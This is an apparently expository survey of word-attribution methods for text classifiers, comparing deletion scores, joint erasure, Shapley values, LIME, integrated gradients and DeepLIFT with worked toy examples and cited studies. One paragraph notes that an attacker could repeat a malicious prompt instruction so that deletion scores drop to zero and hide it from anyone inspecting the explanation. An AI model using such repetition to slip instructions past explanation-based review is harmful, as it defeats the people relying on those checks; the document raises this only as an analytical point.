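Yuan and colleagues measured how often long documents repeat the fact needed to answer a question. In one set of documents, with a median length of 28 pages, the fact also appeared outside the location that the benchmark gives as correct for 19.5% of the test questions. Human reviewers found copies that the first search had missed, which would raise the figure to about a third. The fact was repeated for 54% of questions about financial reports, compared with 4% for tutorial slides. Financial reports restate their main figures in summaries, and many long reviews similarly announce a verdict, argue for it and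 return to it at the end.

Paragraphs of factual text may be less repetitive than film reviews, because an author needs to state a fact only once per paragraph, while an enthusiastic reviewer may praise a film in every sentence. In Liu and colleagues' check, the sum of a paragraph's sentence scores closely tracked the score for the whole paragraph, which would be unlikely if the sentences often duplicated each other.

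The way researchers build their tests can also hide redundancy. DocAttriBench's developers located the evidence for each answer by masking parts of a page one at a time, then filtered out ambiguous cases. Yuan and colleagues found that the benchmark kept 68% of the questions they had judged free of copies but only 37% of those with a copy. They call this an association because they didn't have the filtering records. If the filter is responsible, the benchmark leaves out many of the cases where deleting one thing at a time works worst.

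### Is zero the wrong score?

A deletion score of zero correctly indicates that a word was not necessary. Deleting "superb", for example, would not change the any-praise classifier's output. But most people look at a heat map to find out which words the classifier used, and for that purpose a zero is misleading.

Yuan and colleagues separate three questions: whether an answer depends on one particular passage, whether it depends on the fact, and which passage the model used. Hiding one passage tests the first, and hiding every copy of the fact tests the second. Neither test can show which copy the model used.

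Two programs can give the same output for every text and still use different words. Suppose one scans a review from left to right and stops at the first word of praise, while the other reads the whole review, counts the words of praise, and checks whether the count is above zero. If "superb" is the first word of praise and "witty" comes later, the scanning program never reaches "witty", but the counting program uses both. Deleting words can't distinguish the programs because it reveals only their outputs. Finding out which words a classifier used in this sense requires looking inside it.

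A zero may also mean that the classifier ignores the word. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when two features often occur together, a model can put weight on either or both. If "superb" and "witty" usually appear in the same reviews, one classifier might rely entirely on "superb" and another might respond to either word. In a review containing both words, "witty" scores zero in both classifiers, but "superb" scores high in the first and zero in the second, which shows the difference between them. When every word scores zero but the verdict differs from the one for an empty text, the words must matter jointly.

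Some published rules treat a low score as evidence that the model didn't use the text. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts AttriBoT's deletion scores to decide whether a language model took its answer from a passage or from its own knowledge. The rule sets negative scores to zero and divides each score by the total. With k passages, a passage counts as a source of the answer if its share is at least 1/k. Under the rule, a smaller share means that the model's own knowledge mainly covered the content, and every passage falls into this group if no score is above zero. Two identical passages that state a fact absent from the model's training data would both score zero, so the rule would wrongly attribute the fact to the model's own knowledge.

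Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested how well deletion shows whether a model used the passages it was given. They replaced a value, usually a date, with a false one everywhere it occurred in the passages and asked the model the same question again. They counted the original answer as coming from the passages if the model now gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original one. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers came from memory.

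Abbas and colleagues then checked whether deleting one passage at a time could separate the two groups. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, deletion scored between 0.541 and 0.667. This is probably because of redundancy. If several passages contain the date, or the model can produce it without them, removing one passage makes little difference wherever the answer came from. The best methods they tried averaged about 0.79, which they also consider too inaccurate to act on.

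Researchers also disagree about what redundant words ought to score. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, argue that a good method might be expected to give equal credit to two features if either would be enough. They built images with two patches, either of which produced the same output alone as both did together, and tested whether nine methods credited the patches equally. A method that searches for the smallest region sufficient for the prediction tended to credit only one patch. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, scored best, but it also gave a lot of credit to patches that had no effect on the output, so its equal credit is weak evidence that it explains the prediction well.

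Sengupta and colleagues take the opposite view. They consider a score of zero desirable because it keeps repetition from making a statement look more important. They compare the problem to asking for directions. One person says to turn left, a second repeats the advice, and a third says to turn right. If the traveler turns left, Sengupta and colleagues want the explanation to give most of the credit to the first person and almost none to the second.

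Their formula scores each statement by what it adds to all the others. If two people give redundant advice, neither person's advice adds anything once the other's is available, so both score zero. They prove this for exact duplicates. They also claim that adding redundant material leaves the scores of the original parts unchanged, but this contradicts their proof, because adding a copy of a useful statement reduces the original's score to zero.

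One safety argument for giving redundant words low scores is that an attacker could repeat a malicious instruction in a prompt to make it look legitimate to anyone who reads the explanation. But if one copy is enough to control the model, adding a second gives both a score of zero, which hides the instruction from the person looking for it.

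## Erasing several words at once

Deleting one word at a time can't reveal when words are redundant, so some researchers argue that words that act together must be removed together. One approach is to look for a single set of words whose removal changes the predicted sentiment. Another is to remove many different sets and use the results to assign each word a share of the total effect.

Two of the invented classifiers show how the methods differ. One outputs 0.80 for "the film is not bad", 0.05 without "not", 0.40 without "bad" and 0.50 without either. The other, the any-praise classifier, outputs 0.953 if any of the three praise words ("superb", "witty" and "moving") remains, and 0.119 if all three are deleted.

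### The smallest set that changes the verdict

Li and colleagues proposed joint erasure in the same 2016 paper that brought deletion scores to sentiment analysis. They look for the smallest set of words D for which

label(x without D) ≠ label(x).

In the any-praise review, D contains all three words of praise. In "the film is not bad", removing either "not" or "bad" is enough, because 0.05 and 0.40 are both below 0.5. This sentence therefore has two smallest sets, and if a program reports only one, its reader can't tell that the other exists. Some reviews may have no such set. If a classifier labels even an empty text positive, removing praise from a review that contains no criticism may never change the label.

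Finding D with certainty means trying every combination of words. A 20-word sentence has 1,350 sets of up to three words, but a 120-word review has 288,100, and about 191 million sets of exactly five. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CIDR*, cite a proof that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

A natural shortcut is to delete the highest-scoring word, score the rest again, and repeat until the prediction changes. Chen and colleagues object that an earlier greedy method of this kind assumes monotonicity, roughly that removing more words can only push the output further in the same direction. Double negation breaks this assumption. Deleting the first "not" from "I would not say the film is not funny" lowers the output from 0.65 to 0.10, but deleting the second as well raises it to 0.90. Redundancy causes a different problem. All three words of praise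 score zero, so the shortcut would start with any trivial word that scores slightly above zero.

Li and colleagues instead trained a second network to keep or remove each word in a text, using reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. The sentiment classifier, which stays fixed, then labels the remaining words. The reward is zero if the label stays the same and 1/|D| if it changes, where |D| is the number of words removed, so removing fewer words gives a larger reward. A further term subtracts γ each time the network switches between keeping and removing words within a sentence, which favors removing whole phrases.

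With that term, the highest-scoring set may not be the smallest. Suppose γ is 0.05 and the three words of praise are in the middle of a sentence, with one other word between each. Removing only the praise takes six switches and scores 0.33 − 0.30 = 0.03, while removing the whole five-word run takes two switches and scores 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10.

Li and colleagues tested the method on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, where guests rate aspects such as service and location from 1 to 5. From about 870,000 reviews, they chose 50,000 for each aspect, taking those in which that aspect's rating differed most from the others. They trained two classifiers, a bidirectional LSTM and a memory network, which uses attention to pick out relevant words and sentences. In the four sample reviews they print, they had to erase more words to change the LSTM's prediction than the memory network's, and the passages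 erased for the LSTM sometimes concerned the wrong aspect. They conclude that the memory network is the better model.

The evidence is thin. The paper gives no figures for how often the search succeeded or how close the sets of words it found came to the smallest possible. The LSTM was also a weak classifier, with an accuracy of 29.8% on rooms against 42.0% for a simple model based on single words. With five classes, a change of label may be only a small shift, such as a predicted rating falling from 4 to 3.

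### Sets that are enough by themselves

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, object that the words whose removal changes a decision can be adversarial artifacts, which exploit a quirk of the model and are hard to interpret. They instead look for small sets of words that would produce the same decision if all the other words were missing.

One procedure masks the least important word, rescores the remaining words, and repeats until every word is masked. It then restores words in reverse order until the classifier's output reaches a chosen threshold. The restored words form one "sufficient input subset". The procedure removes that subset from the text and starts again, stopping when the output for the remaining words is below the threshold.

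With a threshold of 0.7, the any-praise review has three such subsets, each containing one word of praise. "The film is not bad" has only one, which contains both "not" and "bad". The subsets therefore show directly whether words are alternatives or depend on each other, which no list of single-word scores does. Finding three one-word subsets in a 20-word sentence takes a moderate amount of computation, about 570 runs.

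The weakness is that the classifier has to label a text that is almost entirely masked. Feng and colleagues used a very similar procedure to show that models stay confident on meaningless remnants, so a sufficient subset may be one of these. It would still describe the model's behavior correctly, but we might learn little from it about how the model handles complete reviews.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Applied to a text, the method starts with no words, adds them one at a time in random order, and records how much the output changes as each word arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders. For a text of n words, this is

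Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [f(S with word i) − f(S)], summed over all sets S of the other words.

The fraction is the probability that exactly the words in S come before word i. If "the film is" stays fixed, "not" and "bad" can come in only two orders.

| Order | Effect of "not" | Effect of "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | −0.10 | +0.40 |
| "bad" first | +0.75 | −0.45 |
| Average | +0.325 | −0.025 |

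The two averages add up to +0.30, the change from 0.50 to 0.80. Deletion counts the interaction of +0.85 twice, whereas Shapley values split it equally between the two words. The value for "bad" is near zero because the word's own effect of −0.45 and its half of the interaction nearly cancel. A word can therefore have a Shapley value near zero despite two large effects, just as it can have a deletion score near zero because other words make it redundant.

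In the any-praise review, only the first word of praise added changes the output, by 0.833. Each word is added first in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.278. Shapley values also help with double negation. In "I would not say the film is not funny", the two "not"s had deletion scores of +0.55 and +0.53. Their Shapley values are −0.115 and −0.135, which add up to the correct total of −0.25.

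The main theoretical argument for Shapley values is that no other method has all of a short list of attractive properties. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, give the following list:

- The scores add up to the total change in output.
- An input that never affects the output scores zero.
- Two inputs with identical roles score the same.
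- If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Nearly identical inputs get nearly identical scores.

Ancona and colleagues also show that deletion, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all give exact Shapley values for a linear model with a baseline of zero. In the additive classifier used for "a charming but slow film", deletion gives the Shapley values of +2 for "charming" and −1 for "slow", measured in log-odds. The methods differ only when one word's effect depends on other words.

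Shapley values add up correctly, but as a result they can give a redundant word the same score as a weaker word that acts independently. In the any-praise review, each word scores 5/3, or about 1.67, in log-odds. A word that always adds 1.67 to the log-odds, whatever surrounds it, gets the same score. The deletion score distinguishes the two cases, because deleting the independent word lowers the log-odds by 1.67, while deleting one of the redundant words changes nothing.

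### The cost of exact scores

An exact calculation needs the classifier's output for every subset of the words. For a 20-word sentence, that means 1,048,576 runs, whereas deleting one word at a time takes 21. At the speed Delaunay reports for language models, the exact calculation would take between 44 minutes and nearly two hours for that sentence. Ancona and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 25 inputs.

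Sampling random orders instead of trying them all gives the right answer on average, but the error shrinks slowly. Suppose the other words in a 20-word sentence make no difference. After 100 orders, the typical error for "bad" is about 0.04. Its true value is −0.025, which is smaller in size than the error, so the sample could easily get the sign wrong. Reducing the error to half the size of the true value takes about 1,150 orders, or 22,000 runs of the classifier.

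Ancona and colleagues propose a shortcut for networks whose internal layers are accessible. For each possible number of other words, it estimates the word's average effect among random sets of that size, then averages these estimates. In the any-praise review, "superb" has an effect of 0.833 with no other praise, zero with one other word and zero with two, which again averages 0.278. The method passes averages and variances through the network layer by layer instead of running every set separately. They report better approximations than existing methods on three datasets, but the method can't explain a commercial classifier that returns only a probability.

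### LIME and random thinning

LIME makes copies of a text with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output based on which words remain. A word's score is its coefficient in that model. Pham and colleagues used 1,000 copies of each text in their tests.

A simplified version drops each word with probability one half and gives all copies equal weight. With enough copies, a word's coefficient is the average output when the word is present minus the average when it is absent. This is 0.60 − 0.275 = +0.325 for "not" and 0.425 − 0.45 = −0.025 for "bad", the same as their Shapley values. In the any-praise review, each of the three words scores 0.208, so the scores add up to 0.625, which is less than the total change of 0.833.

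This version of LIME handles redundancy worse as the number of redundant words grows. With ten words of praise, each has a Shapley value of 0.083 but a LIME score of 0.0016. Only one copy in 1,024 loses all ten words, so a sample of 1,000 copies would contain about one, and possibly none. If the program first chose how many words to drop, with every number equally likely, about one copy in eleven would lose all ten.

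The scores therefore depend on which copies the method creates and how much weight it gives them. KernelSHAP, which Sarpong and Commey describe in their 2026 survey, also fits a linear model, but it weights the copies so that the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if it uses every subset of words. In a 20-word text, a copy with one word missing gets about 48,600 times as much weight as a copy with ten missing. In practice, KernelSHAP also uses only a sample of the copies, so its scores are estimates.

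### Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

Integrated gradients fades the words in instead of removing them. It starts from a baseline b, such as a text made of zero vectors, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. The score of input i is

(x_i − b_i) × ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (b + α(x − b)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

In the saturated unit min(i1 + i2, 1), both inputs rise from 0 to 1 together. The output rises for the first half of the path, where each input's gradient is 1, and stays at 1 for the second half, where both gradients are 0. Each input therefore scores 0.5, although deleting either one alone would not change the output.

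For "the film is not bad", suppose a and b are the strengths of "not" and "bad", each between 0 and 1, and the output is

0.50 − 0.10a − 0.45b + 0.85ab.

This formula matches the classifier on all four texts, and integrated gradients gives "not" +0.325 and "bad" −0.025, the same as the Shapley values. If the last term were 0.85a²b, the outputs for all four texts would stay the same, but integrated gradients would give +0.467 and −0.167. The difference comes entirely from half-strength words, which never occur in a real review. Integrated gradients avoids texts with missing words but still uses unnatural inputs.

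In *CIDR*, Chen and colleagues start from the proposition that every word in a smallest decision-changing set has a positive integrated-gradients score, and extend it to pairs of words. "Bad" in this example is a counterexample, since removing it changes the verdict but its score is negative. Their search could therefore miss valid sets.

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues propose, also gives each input 0.5. It works backwards from the output and divides each difference from the reference input among the internal values that caused it:

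1. On the reference (0, 0), the hidden unit max(0, 1 − i1 − i2) has a value of 1 and the output is 0. On the real input (1, 1), the hidden unit is 0 and the output is 1.
2. The output has therefore risen by 1 because the hidden unit has fallen by 1.
3. Inside the hidden unit, the sum 1 − i1 − i2 has fallen by 2, from 1 to −1, and each input caused half of that fall.
4. Each input therefore gets half of the change in the hidden unit, and so half of the change in the output, which is 0.5.

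DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, while integrated gradients needs one for each step along the path. Both need access to the network's internals. DeepLIFT's scores can differ between two networks that give the same output for every input, which Ancona and colleagues consider a drawback.

A method that handles redundant words may still fail on words that depend on each other. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of min(i1, i2), which outputs the smaller input. If the inputs are 1 and 0.9, integrated gradients gives all 0.9 to the second input and nothing to the first, because only the smaller input affects the output as both rise from zero. DeepLIFT's standard rule does the same. Deletion correctly gives both inputs a score of 0.9, because setting either to zero lowers the output to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule to DeepLIFT that treats positive and negative contributions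 separately and gives each input 0.45.

Their experiments suggest that the importance of saturation depends on the task. On images of handwritten digits, integrated gradients did about as well as multiplying each input by its gradient. The second method fails under saturation, so they conclude that saturation is uncommon in that task. In simulated DNA containing several copies of a short pattern, DeepLIFT with the second rule divided the credit among the copies. The same behavior would be desirable for a review with several words of praise, but they did not test text and leave open how to apply DeepLIFT to recurrent networks.

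### What to compare the text with

Shapley values, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all explain the difference between the output on a text and the output on a baseline, so changing the baseline changes the scores. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If the baseline is (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input ½. If it is (1, 0), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1. Neither result is wrong, because each explains the difference from a different baseline.

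Deletion scores each word against a different baseline, the text without that word, so the scores have no single total to add up to.

To choose a baseline, Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Common choices for text are zero vectors, padding tokens and the average word vector, but none is reliably neutral. Carter and colleagues used averages because they found that zeros affected predictions more. If the any-praise classifier output 0.5 for a text made of padding tokens, and the tokens didn't change its output when real praise was present, each word of praise would score 0.151 instead of 0.278.

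Shrikumar and colleagues also used shuffled DNA sequences as reference inputs. Shuffling breaks up the patterns that matter in DNA, but a shuffled review still contains "superb", "witty" and "moving". If the classifier ignores word order, shuffling would not change its output, so there would be no difference to attribute to individual words.

Shapley values also shrink because the probability scale flattens near 1. In the additive classifier, a single word of praise has a Shapley value of 0.453 in probability, but when there are three such words, each scores only 0.167. Shrikumar and colleagues avoid this by explaining the classifier's output before it is converted to a probability. With two classes, that output can be the log-odds. With more classes, they subtract a word's average contribution across all classes from its contribution to each one, so the word can't count in favor of every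 class.

Sarpong and Commey recommend that researchers report the baseline along with the scores. To show how much such choices can matter, they cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### The loss of natural text

Removing several words at once can reveal redundancy, but it makes a text much less natural than removing one word does. In Pham and colleagues' tests, LIME's multi-word deletions lowered accuracy by 16.38 percentage points on SST, compared with 3.52 for deleting one word. They lowered it by 25.74 points on e-SNLI and 17.85 on MultiRC.

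Deleting half the words in a review also removes real evidence, so unfamiliar input can't be the whole cause. When Pham and colleagues removed a random 30% of the words from SST-2 texts and trained new classifiers on the result, accuracy still fell by 7 points. Most of that fall probably reflects lost information, because those classifiers had been trained on incomplete texts. LIME removes more than 30% of the words, so it probably loses more information, but the tests don't show how much of the 16.38 points comes from each cause.

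Exact Shapley values also depend on texts with many words missing. In a 20-word sentence, only a twentieth of the weight in a word's score goes to the comparison that deletion makes, with the other 19 words present. Half the weight goes to comparisons in which at most nine of the other words remain. If the classifier gives odd outputs on such fragments, the scores will reflect that, even though they will still sum exactly to the difference between the classifier's output on the full sentence and its output with every word removed.

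One remedy is to fill the gaps with likely words. This improved LIME in Pham and colleagues' retraining tests, but not its agreement with human highlights. Filling can also bring redundancy back. Suppose a language model fills each gap in "a ___, ___ and ___ film" with praise 60% of the time, independently of the others. All three fillers will lack praise in only 6.4% of cases, so most of the filled texts, though natural, still contain the evidence that the method was supposed to remove. The any-praise classifier's average output therefore falls only from 0.953 to 0.90, compared with 0.119 if the gaps stay empty.

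### Checking the scores by intervention

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) checked Shapley-type scores by intervening directly in a model. They used SST-2 sentences and GPT-2 Small, but scored internal features instead of words. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal state as many features, with only a few active at a time. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict sentiment from these features, and used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to explain the probes.

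They then strengthened features one at a time and measured how much this changed GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. For the probe with a hidden layer, the three methods agreed fairly well with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80). But their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and none reliably predicted the direction of those effects, so methods can agree without being faithful.

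In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited 100 pairs of sentences so that the source of the change in sentiment was known. When they added a clause that expressed sentiment, SHAP scored 0.792 at identifying the affected features, where guessing scores 0.5. When they deleted the only sentiment word, SHAP scored 0.520, although GPT-2's output shifted in the right direction in 77% of those pairs. They suggest that a deletion spreads the change over many features, each of which changes too little to detect.

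These results are weak evidence about word scores. They concern internal features, not words, and they compare explanations of a probe with effects on GPT-2's own output, so even a perfect explanation of the probe could match those effects poorly. Testing one feature at a time can also miss joint effects. For example, removing "superb" alone from the any-praise review changes nothing, so the same kind of test on words would make its Shapley value of 0.278 look like an error.
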